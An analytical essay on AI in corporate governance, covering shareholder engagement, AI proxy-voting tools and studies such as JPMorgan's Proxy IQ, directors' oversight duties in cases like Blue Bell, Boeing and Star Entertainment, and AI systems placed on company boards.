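Elroy Dimson, Oğuzhan Karakaş and Xi Li studied a less intensive kind of engagement on a much larger scale. *Active Ownership* (Karakaş, 2015) summarises their work on an unnamed asset manager, one of the 100 largest in the world. The manager contacted 613 American companies about environmental, social and governance questions between 1999 and 2009. The study covers 2,152 sequences of contacts, each pursuing a particular request.

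The companies made the requested change in 18% of these sequences. Requests about governance succeeded 24% of the time and environmental and social ones 13%. A success typically took two or three contacts and about a year. Over the year after the first contact, the companies' shares returned 2.3% more than those of companies of similar size. The figure was 7.1% for successful engagements, and the researchers found no market reaction to unsuccessful ones. These numbers fit together if the unsuccessful engagements averaged a small gain that was hard to distinguish from chance:

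$$0.18 \times 7.1\% + 0.82 \times 1.2\% \approx 2.3\%$$

The study also found that profitability and governance improved more after successful engagements than after failed ones. This comparison removes some of the selection problem, because the manager chose the companies in both groups, but the companies still chose whether to agree. Success was more likely at companies with the capacity to change and room for improvement, and such companies might have done better anyway. A board that expects a good year may also find it easier to grant an investor's request.

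Together, the two studies make it likely that private engagement can change companies, especially when a well-paid team holds a large stake and can credibly threaten the board. They give much less reason to expect change from an investor that signs a code and writes to hundreds of companies a year.

### How many hours a company gets

Bebchuk and Hirst's 2019 paper on index funds counted 45 stewardship staff at BlackRock, 21 at Vanguard and 12 at State Street. Each manager held shares in more than 11,000 companies. If one person works 1,800 hours a year, BlackRock's team had at most

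$$\frac{45 \times 1{,}800}{11{,}000} \approx 7.4 \text{ hours}$$

per company per year. The same calculation gives about 3.4 hours for Vanguard and 2 for State Street. That time had to cover research and voting as well as meetings, and a team twice the size of BlackRock's would still have had only about 15 hours.

The managers do not spread their time evenly, so thousands of small companies may get no conversation. Hermes's approach needs far more time than these averages allow. If two people attended each of its ten meetings, and each spent four hours per meeting including preparation, the meetings alone would take 80 hours per company. Letters, site visits and calls to other shareholders would add to that.

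### What AI could add to the dialogue

AI could do much of the preparation. It could read the reports of all 11,000 companies, pick out those that have fallen behind, draft questions and check a year later whether a company had kept its promises. Under the 2026 code, signatories must describe any technology they use for stewardship, and they "cannot delegate their responsibility". An investor could therefore send a letter written by AI but would remain accountable for its contents.

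Letters that take little effort to produce might also carry less weight. At present, a detailed letter shows that somebody thought the matter was worth several hours' work. If every investor could send one to every company, directors would have little reason to read them and might have software reply. Companies are already preparing to use AI in their reports. In the FRC's July 2026 survey, *AI in corporate reporting* (2026), 27 of 30 respondents from the largest listed companies said their organisations were training staff in response to generative AI, compared with 40 of 73 from other companies.

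AI would help less with the part of Hermes's work that depended on power. The fund's influence came from its shares, from other institutions willing to vote with it, and from directors who knew it might remove them. Its managers also mentioned softer influences, such as directors' wish to do right by the company, or a chief executive's need for outside support to overcome a chairman's opposition. An investor could use these softer influences only where humans still held such positions.

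If an AI manager ran the company, it could answer every investor's questions at any length, so the company would no longer be short of time for these conversations. The law would still forbid it to give favoured investors price-sensitive information, and it would have to comply in thousands of conversations at once. Its agreement to an investor's request would also be weak evidence that the company would change. A chief executive who promises to sell a division has to carry out the sale and face the same investor next year, whereas the AI system that talks to investors might not be the one that makes the decisions. An investor who wanted a change would therefore do better to ask the directors to alter the AI manager's instructions, and then ask for proof that they had done so.

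## JPMorgan and the use of AI to decide how shares are voted

An investment manager that has agreed to vote its clients' shares faces thousands of decisions every spring. Most managers buy help from proxy advisers, chiefly ISS and Glass Lewis. In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset-management business stopped taking their advice on American companies and began using its own AI tool instead. Researchers have tested whether AI gives better voting advice than proxy advisers do, and some want AI to vote on behalf of individual savers.

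### How much proxy advisers move votes

In *The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms* (2016), Nadya Malenko and Yao Shen separated ISS's influence from investors' own objections. In 2010 and 2011, ISS examined executive pay more closely at companies whose share returns were below their industry's median, so it was more likely to oppose the pay plan of a company just below the median than that of a similar company just above it. By comparing these companies, Malenko and Shen estimated that a negative recommendation cuts support by about 25 percentage points. A drop of that size would defeat a pay plan that would otherwise have won 70% of the vote, but not a typical plan, which wins about 92%.

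About 25% of mutual funds leave their voting entirely to ISS, according to the finance professors Choonsik Lee and Matthew Souther in a post for ECGI. These funds may hold much less than a quarter of the votes, since the largest managers write their own policies.

Lee and Souther also describe a possible conflict of interest. ISS and Glass Lewis sell consulting to companies whose proposals they later assess for investors, so a company might buy consulting in the hope of a more favorable recommendation. ISS says a "firewall" separates the two businesses, but outsiders have little way to check this because the firms do not disclose their consulting clients.

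President Trump objects to proxy advisers on political grounds. LexBlog reports that on 11 December 2025 he signed an executive order about their promotion of "radical politically-motivated agendas". The order directs the SEC to consider making them register as investment advisers and disclose more about their methods and conflicts of interest. The SEC must also consider whether managers who follow the same adviser's recommendations form a "group", the question that arose over the Exxon election. Winston & Strawn's *A Turning Point for Proxy Advisors* adds that ISS and Glass Lewis might become fiduciaries under federal pension law, which would hold them to stricter standards. Glass Lewis had already decided to drop its single standard policy in 2027.

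### What JPMorgan's tool does and what people still decide

Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, had called the advisers "incompetent", according to *Jamie Dimon’s bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow* (Torrenzano, 2026). An internal memo, quoted in The Daily Upside's *J.P. Morgan Asset Management Votes With Its Feet on Proxy Advisors*, introduced the replacement, Proxy IQ, which analyses proprietary data from more than 3,000 annual meetings. The tool also helps manage the votes and gives recommendations to portfolio managers, according to *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026). Erdoes (2026), who runs the bank's asset and wealth management, writes in *Letter to Shareholders* that JPMorgan has used it for all its American votes since 1 April.

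Press reports linked the decision to more than $7 trillion in assets, but much of that is in bonds, cash and other assets without votes. J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *2025 Investment Stewardship Report* (2026) lists about $1.3 trillion in equities worldwide. It also shows that the stewardship team grew by seven people in 2025, to 31, while JPMorgan was automating.

J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Global proxy voting guidelines* (2026) describe a voting process in which people make the decisions, and do not mention Proxy IQ. A committee of senior staff approves the guidelines each year. Some guidelines fix the vote in advance, and a portfolio manager or stewardship specialist who wants to depart from one must take the case to an official called the proxy administrator. Other questions, such as executive pay, mergers and contested elections, need case-by-case decisions. The administrator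 settles the familiar ones and sends the rest to portfolio managers, who may vote their own clients' shares differently from one another.

Outside firms still transmit JPMorgan's votes and decide some of them. JPMorgan may delegate the vote if, for example, only certain index portfolios hold the shares, or if its own bankers are advising the company on a merger or a defence against activists. In the second case, the bank could earn large fees from a company whose future its asset manager is voting on. Delegating the vote is one of JPMorgan's remedies for such conflicts of interest, although it has stopped relying on advisers that may have conflicts of their own.

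Wells Fargo's wealth-management business reportedly stopped using ISS soon afterwards. *JP Morgan Replaces Proxy Advisors with Internal AI Platform, “Proxy IQ”* (2026) describes this as a "fragmentation era" for investors' votes and warns companies of possible extra work. A board that once had to satisfy two advisers may now have to work out the criteria used by dozens of investors' systems.

### Brian Daly's condition for using AI

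The SEC's Brian Daly spoke about proxy voting the day after the news of JPMorgan's decision, according to ESG Dive. In the text published by the SEC, *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, he invites investment managers to imagine an AI agent that reads hundreds of proxy statements, compares them with the manager's values and recommends votes almost for free. He says that AI done right "enhances—not replaces—human judgment", and that somebody must train such agents and review their output, though he does not say how much review is enough.

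This condition may be difficult to meet. Elsewhere in the speech, Daly complains that many managers treat a proxy adviser's recommendation as their default vote. They are free to override it, but doing so takes effort. An AI recommendation can become a default in the same way. Glass Lewis warns in *The Fiduciary Test for AI in Proxy Voting* that tired, rushed reviewers start agreeing with AI output that sounds convincing. Glass Lewis sells a competing service, but the warning is plausible.

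One response is to save people's attention for the difficult cases. The makers of Proxywise AI, the start-up's voting system, write in a post for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that human judgment belongs mostly in the "last 10%". But a person or a program has to pick that 10%. Suppose a manager votes on 30,000 items and its software marks 27,000 as routine. If the software is wrong about 1% of those, 270 bad votes go through unreviewed. Checking a few hundred routine votes at random would at least show roughly how often this happens.

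### A model that predicts share prices

Bakker, Couvert and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Proxy Advisor*, built a system that recommends whichever vote should raise the share price. It is not a chatbot. It combines three statistical learning methods, which estimate how a company's shares will perform over the three days around a vote, relative to what the market's movement would explain. The system makes one estimate for the proposal passing and another for it failing:

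$$\text{vote For if } \; \text{predicted return if it passes} > \text{predicted return if it fails}$$

For example, the model recommends voting for a proposal if it predicts a gain of 0.4% from passing and a loss of 0.2% from failing. Its inputs are public facts about the company, such as profits, size, debt and governance ratings, along with the proposal's topic and whether management or a shareholder sponsored it. A language model, GPT-5.2, only sorted the proposals by topic.

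The researchers started with over 200,000 proposals at American companies from 2007 to 2024 and kept the 4,270 that won between 30% and 70% of the vote, because share prices seldom react to results investors expected. The system learned from earlier years and then made recommendations for 2020 to 2024.

When the result matched its recommendation, the shares did about one percentage point better than when it did not. The gap was 1.5 points in the 181 closest votes and 0.5 points in the full sample of 2,053. Most of it came from falls in price after votes that went against the recommendation. A year later, companies where the result had matched also had faster growth in sales, profitability and output per worker, though not in return on equity or Tobin's Q. Results that matched ISS's or Glass Lewis's advice brought no significant gain, and adding that advice to the system's inputs did not improve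 it. (The advisers do not supply their recommendations to academics, so the researchers used another study's estimates, worked out from how funds had voted.)

The system is hard to please, as its support for these contested proposals shows:

| | Management proposals | Shareholder proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | 87% | 16% |
| AI system | 23% | 12% |
| ISS | 20% | 91% |
| Glass Lewis | 49% | 69% |

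Bakker and colleagues call the system's position a middle ground between shareholders and the advisers. But someone who voted against every contested proposal would agree with the system about four times in five, so some of the gain may come from blanket opposition rather than careful judgment of each company.

They also suggest that shareholders may be better than the advisers at spotting valuable proposals, because results matched the AI's recommendation 53% of the time and ISS's only 28%. The table gives two reasons for doubt. Shareholders approved 87% of the management proposals and the system favoured 23%, so if the two had nothing to do with each other they would still agree on

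$$0.87 \times 0.23 + 0.13 \times 0.77 \approx 30\%$$

of them. The actual figure was 35%. For shareholder proposals, chance would give about 76%, and the actual figure was 78%. The comparison with ISS is also lopsided, because a management proposal often becomes contested only when ISS opposes it. The sample leaves out the many ordinary proposals on which ISS, management and shareholders all agreed.

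Close results may not be random, since Bach and Metzger found that managers win most close votes on shareholder proposals. Bakker and colleagues tested for unnatural bunching of results near 50% and found none, but they appear to have tested all proposals together. Managers want their own proposals to finish just above 50% and shareholders' proposals just below it, so the two kinds of bunching could cancel out.

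Even so, the system made its predictions without information from the future, so the study is good evidence that public data contain clues shareholders have missed. The size of the benefit is less certain, and it would change if many investors took the advice, because the votes would no longer be close and the market would expect the results.

### Checking ISS against its own rules

Lee and Souther set AI the more modest task of recommending a vote for or against shareholder proposals, as ISS would. They gave Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, over 5,000 proposals from 2009 to 2021, each with the sponsor's argument, management's reply and the relevant ISS guideline.

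The AI agreed with ISS about 74% of the time. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how often ISS supported these proposals, because if ISS supported 70% of them, a program that always answered "for" would score 70%. Agreement was higher where ISS's guidelines were explicit, but the guidelines have become much less explicit. The proportion that call for "case-by-case" decisions rose from under 15% in 2010 to nearly 45% in 2021. Case-by-case guidelines are difficult for an outsider to enforce, even with AI.

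When a company had hired governance consultants, the model was more likely to support a shareholder proposal that ISS opposed. Management would want ISS to oppose such proposals. But Lee and Souther say they cannot show that anyone bought a recommendation. The consultants may have had no connection with ISS and may simply have helped companies explain themselves.

The model's recommendations also helped predict shareholder support after accounting for ISS's recommendations. Unlike ISS's, they predicted later environmental and social incidents at the companies. Both results may partly reflect memorization, because Llama 3.3 was trained on text written up to 2023, which could have included reports of some of the votes and scandals. Memorization is less of a concern for the 74% agreement, since ISS's individual recommendations are mostly private. Lee and Souther want AI to audit proxy advisers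 rather than replace them, and even this older model seems good enough to find cases worth reviewing.

### An AI representative for each saver

*Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving every saver in a fund an AI model that votes as that saver would. This would be more personal than pass-through voting, which offers savers a short menu of policies. For example, a saver could support climate proposals in general but not in the industry where they work.

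Savers would first answer multiple-choice and open-ended questions, perhaps in a long interview. A language model would use the answers to estimate how likely each saver is to support each proposal, and the fund would weight the estimates by how much each saver has invested. Savers would then receive a notice of each vote with the reasons for it, and could correct the model.

Adding up the estimates sounds simple, but the method can decide the result. Suppose a fund has three savers:

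| Saver | Invested | Estimated chance of support |
|---|---|---|
| A | $40,000 | 90% |
| B | $35,000 | 40% |
| C | $25,000 | 40% |

If the fund uses the probabilities, support is

$$0.40 \times 90\% + 0.35 \times 40\% + 0.25 \times 40\% = 60\%$$

If it first rounds each saver to yes or no, only A counts as a yes, and support is 40%. A fund that casts all its shares with its majority would then vote against the proposal, whereas without rounding it would vote for it. Fulay and colleagues leave both choices open.

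They have not tried the idea on shareholders, so nobody yet knows how accurately it would predict their votes. The nearest evidence is a 2024 study in which Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 Americans for two hours each and had a language model answer survey questions as each of them would. The model predicted people's answers 85% as accurately as they reproduced their own answers two weeks later. But people already have opinions on many survey questions, whereas few savers have one on whether a particular company should separate the jobs of chairman and chief executive.

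For that reason, Fulay and colleagues hope that AI could eventually predict how savers would vote if they had time to study the question. They recognise that savers who leave everything to their representatives may gradually lose the ability to judge what is done in their name. But they argue that most savers have so little influence now that a representative could still increase it.

### How would an owner know the vote was a good one?

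A model can predict votes accurately without serving the voters' interests. Individual shareholders mostly vote as management recommends, so a model trained on their votes would score well on accuracy by favoring management. It would then vote the same way for millions of savers who have never voted.

Share prices are a better guide to savers' financial interests, but an imperfect one. Someone who owns an index fund gains nothing if one company's shares rise because it took business from another company in the fund. Some savers also care about things other than money, and Bakker and colleagues accept that their system measures only value. Price reactions also reflect only what investors understand at the time. If an AI manager raised profits by taking a risk that nobody had noticed, the company's shares would go up, and a system trained on share prices would learn to favor such decisions.

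The claim that AI representatives can predict what an informed saver would want is harder to check, but a fund could test it. Luigi Zingales and colleagues have proposed "investor assemblies", in which about 150 randomly chosen savers would study and debate the issues, then write guidelines for the fund. With a similar group, a fund could record each AI representative's prediction, give the savers a weekend with the documents and some experts, and compare the predictions with what the savers then wanted. This would cost far less than educating every saver, and it would show whether the representatives were any better than a simple rule such as following the board.

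### What happens when many voters use the same models

Cheap AI voting could overcome small shareholders' apathy, because one interview with an AI representative might cover their votes at thousands of companies. It could also let large investors study every company instead of only the biggest or most controversial.

The trouble is that all these voters might make the same mistakes. Suppose 101 investors with equal holdings vote on a merger, and each has an 80% chance of judging it correctly. If their errors are independent, the chance that a majority gets it wrong is less than one in a billion. If they all follow the same model, it is 20%. If they divide equally among three models whose errors are independent, the majority is wrong whenever at least two of the models are:

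$$3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3 \approx 10\%$$

Real models are not that independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues found that, on one set of test questions, two models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. Models can share leanings about companies too. *Your AI, Not Your View* (2025) describes an experiment that gives a model equally strong reasons to buy and to sell a stock, ten times in varying order. If the model chooses "buy" nine times, the preference must come from its training, because the evidence was balanced. Most of the models tested leaned towards large companies. If AI voters had a similar leaning, they might support the boards of large companies more often than they should.

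Voting is already concentrated. When ISS makes a mistake, the hundreds of funds that copy it make the same one, so five or six competing AI models might be an improvement. But investors who each build their own system may be more alike than they seem if the systems rely on the same few developers' models. If copying a proxy adviser can turn managers into a "group", regulators may one day ask whether using the same AI can too.

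Companies will also learn to tailor their filings to the models. Sean Cao and colleagues showed in *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (2023) that companies whose filings attract many automated downloads avoid words that text-analysis software counts as negative. An AI manager could go much further by writing a thousand versions of a pay proposal, testing them on the models that investors use, and filing the version that wins the most support. The models' mistakes could also hurt honest companies. Sadowsky (2026), in *When AI decides how shareholders vote, boards need to rethink governance*, imagines a system that confuses a board's chair with a disgraced executive of the same name. The company might never find out, and would have no analyst to call before the vote. If many investors used that system, the error could cause the chair to lose an election.

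The risk to shareholders would be greatest if one developer supplied both the AI manager and the models that judge it. The developer would then be selling to both the company and its investors, as ISS does with its consulting, and would have an interest in its manager looking competent. Even without that incentive, the models might rate the manager too highly, because experiments have found that language models tend to rate their own writing above that of other models. Investors could insist on using a different developer from the company's. They could also run several developers' models on every ballot and send the disagreements to a person, which would cost very little. This would catch a mistake made by one model but miss a mistake made by all of them, because there would be no disagreement to send.

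## Blue Bell and Star Entertainment: the duty of directors to oversee, and AI

Shareholders who sue directors over a bad decision usually lose. They have a better chance if the directors barely monitored the company. This kind of claim would matter most at a company where an AI manager makes the decisions and humans only supervise.

Directors owe the company loyalty, which forbids them to put their own interests first, and care, which requires them to inform themselves before they decide. In *Back to Basics* (2026), Lori Will, a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, explains that the *duty of care* concerns how directors reach a decision, whatever its results. Under the *business judgment rule*, courts do not second-guess loyal, informed and honest decisions, and a shareholder who challenges a decision must show that it lacked one of these qualities. According to Will, the rule exists because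 directors would stop taking risks if they faced a lawsuit over every failed bet, and because judges are not trained to run businesses.

The rule protects some very poor decisions. Open Casebook's *The Duty of Care* describes how a New York court cleared American Express's directors although they had given up a tax benefit worth $80 million in today's money and got nothing convincing in return. Even careless directors seldom pay damages, because most large Delaware companies have charters that exempt directors from damages for breaching the duty of care. The exemption cannot cover bad faith, so shareholders seeking damages from directors for poor supervision have to prove bad faith.

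### From Caremark to McDonald's

The *oversight duty* is usually named after Caremark, a health-care company that had financial arrangements with doctors who referred patients to it. These led to $250 million in criminal and civil penalties, according to Case Briefs Co's *In Re Caremark Intern, Inc. Derivative Litigation*. Shareholders sued the directors, then agreed to a settlement under which the directors paid nothing. Chancellor William Allen approved the settlement in 1996 because the claims were weak, but he also wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure information about serious problems reaches them.

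Delaware's Supreme Court adopted this standard in 2006. Directors breach the duty if they make no attempt to set up a reporting system, or if they have one and consciously ignore what it shows. Goodwin's *The Caremark Chimera* (2019) explains that shareholders must show that the directors knew they were not doing their jobs or ignored warnings. A disaster or a failed reporting system does not prove a breach.

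For years hardly any suit met this test. One exception concerned Blue Bell, a large American manufacturer that sold only ice cream. In 2015 listeria in its ice cream killed three people. Blue Bell recalled all its products, shut all its plants and laid off over a third of its staff, according to the Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Its managers had received positive listeria tests well before the outbreak. The board had no committee for food safety and no regular time to discuss it, and the minutes showed no sign that anyone had told the directors about the tests.

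Blue Bell answered that it had safety manuals and government inspections, and that managers regularly briefed the board on operations. The lower court dismissed the suit, but the Supreme Court unanimously revived it. The manuals and inspections showed that the company had tried to make safe ice cream, but not that the board had tried to find out whether it was succeeding. According to JD Supra, the opinion suggests that a court may infer a breach if regular board reports don't mention a compliance issue critical to the company. The case settled for $60 million.

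The Boeing case involved automated flight-control software. In October 2018 the software repeatedly pushed down the nose of a 737 MAX, which crashed and killed all 189 people on board. A second crash followed in March 2019. No board committee was responsible for overseeing aircraft safety, and the board did not regularly discuss safety at its meetings, according to StudyBuddy Pro's *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*. In 2021 the Court of Chancery let the suit against the directors continue because the shareholders had adequately alleged both that the board had no system for overseeing safety before the first crash and that it ignored warnings afterward, as The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021) reports.

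In January 2023 Vice Chancellor Travis Laster extended the duty to officers, the executives below the board, in a case involving McDonald's. Shareholders had accused the company's head of human resources of ignoring widespread sexual harassment and of harassing employees himself. Laster ruled that officers must watch for problems in their own areas and report them upward. They may also have to report an especially glaring problem outside those areas, according to *2024 Caremark Developments*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The shareholders still lost in March, when Laster found that the directors had responded to the warnings. Because the directors did not face a serious risk of liability themselves, the board could decide whether to sue the executive.

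Most oversight suits, like the one against McDonald's, end before trial. Even in Blue Bell and Boeing, the courts decided only that the suits could proceed, and both settled before a judge ruled on whether the directors had breached their duty. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance nevertheless describes judges as more receptive to these suits in recent years. Will thinks the trend has gone too far, and that shareholders now combine inconsistent theories to blame directors whenever something bad happens. Blue Bell and Boeing are poor examples of this, because neither board had a system for monitoring the most obvious danger in its business.

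### What Star's directors did not know

Star Entertainment runs casinos in Australia. Its largest *junket*, a business that brings in high-spending gamblers, was Suncity. Suncity's yearly turnover at Star rose from about A$2.1 billion to A$5.9 billion between 2017 and 2019. Star kept dealing with Suncity despite reports of criminal links. It also let customers gamble using Chinese bank cards, which the card company prohibited, and misled its own bank about this. These figures and allegations come from *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties* (2026), published by ASIC, the Australian companies regulator. ASIC sued the entire board and several executives for breaching their duty of care. Unlike a Delaware shareholder, it did not have to prove bad faith.

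Justice Michael Lee gave judgment in *ASIC v Bekier* on 5 March 2026. ASIC proved four of its seven claims against the former chief executive, Matthias Bekier, and all three against the former general counsel, Paula Martin (Hanrahan, 2026, *ASIC and The Star*). Among other things, they had failed to tell the board about serious risks. In June, Lee fined Bekier A$700,000 and disqualified him for six years, and fined Martin A$400,000 and disqualified her for seven (Halstead, Brolsma and colleagues, 2026, *ASIC v Bekier*). Both are appealing against the March judgment.

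Lee cleared all seven non-executive directors. They could rely on management without checking its work unless they knew something that would have made a careful director suspicious, and on the evidence they did not. In 2018 the accounting firm KPMG had found deficiencies in how Star vetted junkets, but the directors received only a summary that did not detail them, according to JD Supra's *The Star Decision*. A 235-page set of board papers also did not draw their attention to a background check on one of Star's business associates, whom the Chinese authorities had reportedly detained over money laundering.

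The omissions that kept the board ignorant therefore also helped protect it from liability. Lee was uneasy about the board and wrote that the minutes showed little sustained questioning, even where risks were obvious. Delaware's Blue Bell decision partly addresses this problem, because complete silence on a critical subject can count against directors. But a reassuring summary is harder for shareholders to attack, since the board did receive a report.

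The directors had also argued that nobody could expect them to read such long papers in full. Lee rejected this, saying that directors control how much paper they receive and when. According to AICD's *AI and board reporting*, he described modern board papers as summaries of summaries on top of detailed reports and appendices, and recognised that directors now use AI to cope with them. He did not object to such help in itself, but he did object to directors privately relying on "computer-generated distillations" without an agreed policy, as Mallesons' *Section 180 in action* reports. In his view, technology may help directors understand their papers but "cannot displace judgment".

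These remarks are guidance more than precedent, because the events at Star took place before ChatGPT existed and the result did not depend on anyone's use of AI. They also leave open what a director should do if the underlying record is too long for any human to read. A director who reads 235 pages can check an AI summary against them, but a director supervising an AI manager may have only summaries.

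### May directors leave decisions to AI?

Andrew Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, explained the Australian rules in a lecture, *Corporate responsibility and directors’ duties in the era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Directors may delegate their powers to an employee or "any other person". An AI system is not legally a person, so directors cannot delegate to it directly, but they can delegate to a manager who uses AI. They are not responsible for what the manager does if they had good reason to think the manager reliable and competent. Bell asks whether "competent" means competent at the task, at using AI, or both. He suggests that if the manager only passes on the AI's answer, the board may in substance have delegated to the AI.

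Directors who rely on AI for advice face a similar difficulty. Australian law presumes that a director's reliance on a suitable employee or expert was reasonable, but only if the director also assessed the advice independently. Independent assessment is hard when nobody can see how the AI reached its answer. The law firm McCullough Robertson's *Directors checked their duties twice* (2025) suggests workable checks: directors should satisfy themselves that management understands and tests its tools and has disclosed their limits, and that the output is plausible and fits other information.

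Bell thinks it extremely doubtful that a director who simply adopts an AI's recommendation could use the Australian business judgment rule as a defence. Bekier had lost that defence on one issue at Star because, by his own evidence, he had not considered it. On the same reasoning, the rule would not cover most of what an AI manager does, since no director would have considered the individual decisions. It might cover the board's decision to use the AI and the limits the board set. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise treats whether and how to adopt AI as a question for the board.

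Some scholars worry about the opposite mistake, using AI too little. Patrick O'Malley argues that courts will increasingly ask whether directors used every AI tool that could have improved their information. Florian Möslein thinks the duty to be informed may become a duty to obtain AI predictions. Bell, who discusses both, thinks it would be too prescriptive to require directors to consult everything AI can find, because boards often have to decide quickly. Andrew Godwin's position, which is easier to apply, is that consulting AI can help show that a director's belief was rational, but the belief must still be the director's own.

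Delaware's statute is somewhat more generous to directors. It protects those who rely in good faith on the company's records and on reports from officers, employees and carefully chosen experts. A board could argue that an AI manager's reports are company records. A court might well accept this argument for a table of sales figures but hesitate over a recommendation to close a factory.

### Four million loan decisions

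Suppose a lender's AI manager decides four million loan applications a year and logs its reasons for each. At 30 seconds per entry, one person would need about 33,000 hours, or more than 18 working years, to read one year's log.

The log would probably not count as a *reporting system* by itself. Blue Bell had its listeria results on file too, but they did not reach the board. The lender's directors would need a way to learn what was in the log, such as a committee responsible for lending law that regularly receives figures on approvals, defaults and complaints. Having an outside tester report directly to the committee would also help.

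A *warning sign* might appear only when decisions are added up. Each refusal could look sensible while the AI approved 70% of men and 55% of women with the same income and credit history. Federal law forbids lenders to turn people down because of their sex, so a director who saw those figures would have to find out what was causing the gap. If nobody had calculated the approval rates, shareholders could not argue that the directors ignored a warning. They would have to argue that the board had no real system for detecting discrimination.

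Directors would be acting in *bad faith* if they saw the figures and left the AI running because the loans were profitable, or if they cancelled the outside tests after an unwelcome result. Directors who commissioned a competent test and were mistakenly told the AI was fine would not be acting in bad faith, even if thousands of women had wrongly lost loans.

Shareholders would have much less chance of winning if the AI had broken no law but lent to people who could not repay. In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed most of a suit over Citigroup's losses on subprime mortgages, including the oversight claim, because misjudging a business risk is not the same as ignoring misconduct. Similarly, shareholders would probably have no claim if an AI manager set prices too low, but they might if it fixed prices with competitors and the board ignored the evidence.

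The board could have a second AI system read the whole log, but it would then have to deal with false alarms. If 400 of the four million decisions were unlawful, and the checker caught 99% of those but also flagged 0.5% of the lawful ones, the proportion of its alerts that were correct would be

$$\frac{396}{396 + 19{,}998} \approx 2\%$$

A director who dismissed a single alert could honestly say it was probably false. That excuse would be much weaker for dismissing all 20,394, because about 396 of them would be real. A sensible board would have people investigate a sample and report what they found.

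### Lawsuits about AI so far

The best-known AI cases concern wrongs other than poor oversight. Bell reports that American investors have filed 51 class actions in five years over AI-related statements, such as exaggerated claims about what a company's AI could do. These suits are about what companies told investors, but a board could oversee its AI badly without making any false statement.

In two cases, executives or directors followed ChatGPT's advice. The chief executive of Krafton, a South Korean games publisher, wanted to avoid paying up to $250 million more for a studio the company had bought. Krafton's lawyers warned him of the risks, so he asked ChatGPT and followed most of its suggestions. The Court of Chancery found that Krafton had broken the contract by dismissing key employees without valid cause and taking control of the studio. *AI in the boardroom* (Neely, 2026) recounts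 the Australian case *WLLHLL Holdings v Drebber*, in which two directors used ChatGPT to plan the removal of a third shareholder. ChatGPT cited a clause that did not exist in the company's constitution, and the judge found that the directors had treated the shareholder oppressively.

Neither case tested the oversight duty, but both show how useful written records can be to plaintiffs. Krafton's chief executive had deleted his chats, but the court still used ChatGPT's output as evidence. Neely concludes that board minutes should let an outsider tell the AI's analysis from the directors' own reasoning. If the manager were an AI, the minutes would need to show what limits the directors set on it, what they asked about its decisions, and when they overruled it.

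### What shareholders can recover

Shareholders can bring an oversight claim only after the harm, so they cannot use it to choose the AI manager, require a test or stop a risky decision. Directors who fear a lawsuit may supervise more carefully, but the financial threat is limited. Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to the company. The crashes had cost Boeing about $22.5 billion by 2020, according to Quimbee's *In re Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, so the settlement recovered about 1% of the loss.

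Shareholders also need evidence before they can sue. The investor who sued Blue Bell's directors first used his right under Delaware law to inspect company records, which let him show what the minutes left out. In 2025 Delaware narrowed that right mainly to formal documents such as minutes and papers given to the board, although a court can order more in limited circumstances. The right would usually not cover an AI manager's log unless the directors had received it, so a board that never asked for the log would also make it harder for shareholders to get.

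## AI systems given seats on boards, and the laws that require a human

The directors of Blue Bell and Star were human, so shareholders or regulators could sue them and ask what they had known. Since 2014, several companies have announced that an AI system has joined their board or management. These announcements usually overstate the system's legal position, which is in any case a poor guide to how much the system influences decisions.

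### VITAL, Tang Yu and Aiden Insight

In May 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong biotechnology investment firm, said that an algorithm called VITAL had joined its board. Fergana News, a Central Asian news site, repeats the usual account that VITAL could vote on investments. VITAL was not legally a director, because Hong Kong allows only humans and, at some private companies, other companies to be directors. Dmitry Kaminskiy, the firm's managing partner, later described it as an observer. He also said that the human members had agreed to make only investments that VITAL supported. If so, the algorithm had no legal vote but could veto any investment, a power that a single human director does not normally have. Kaminskiy credited VITAL with keeping the firm out of overhyped companies, though outsiders cannot check this.

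NetDragon, a Chinese games company, announced in August 2022 that Tang Yu, an "AI-powered virtual humanoid robot", would be the rotating chief executive of its main subsidiary. This was a management title, not a board seat, but Chinese law also bars people without full legal capacity from senior management, so software with no legal capacity could hardly qualify. NetDragon described Tang Yu's work as data analysis, risk management and speeding up routine processes. Press reports later noted that NetDragon's shares had beaten the Hong Kong market over the following six months, but too many other things move a games company's shares for this to be evidence about Tang Yu.

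Aiden Insight, which joined the board of Abu Dhabi's International Holding Company (IHC) in February 2024, is a non-voting observer, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office. A board observer attends meetings and may contribute, but generally has none of a director's duties. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan chairs both IHC and G42, the Emirati AI company that built Aiden with Microsoft.

After Aiden's first meeting, IHC (2024) said that Aiden's analysis had helped the board make well-informed decisions. Middle East AI News' *IHC confirms AI board observer as strategic cornerstone* reports that a second version of Aiden, which runs on IHC's own computers, attended the meeting on first-quarter 2025 results. Nearly everything known about Aiden's performance comes from IHC, and none of it identifies a decision that the board would have made differently without Aiden.

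### SKAI's disputed vote

On 26 September 2025 the government of Kazakhstan elected an AI system called SKAI to the board of its sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna. The government is the fund's only shareholder, and the fund holds the state's stakes in the country's largest railway, energy, mining and telecoms companies. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) describes SKAI as a "digital independent member" with voting rights. SKAI is based on a Kazakh language model, draws on the board's decisions since 2008, and runs on a supercomputer owned by one of the fund's companies.

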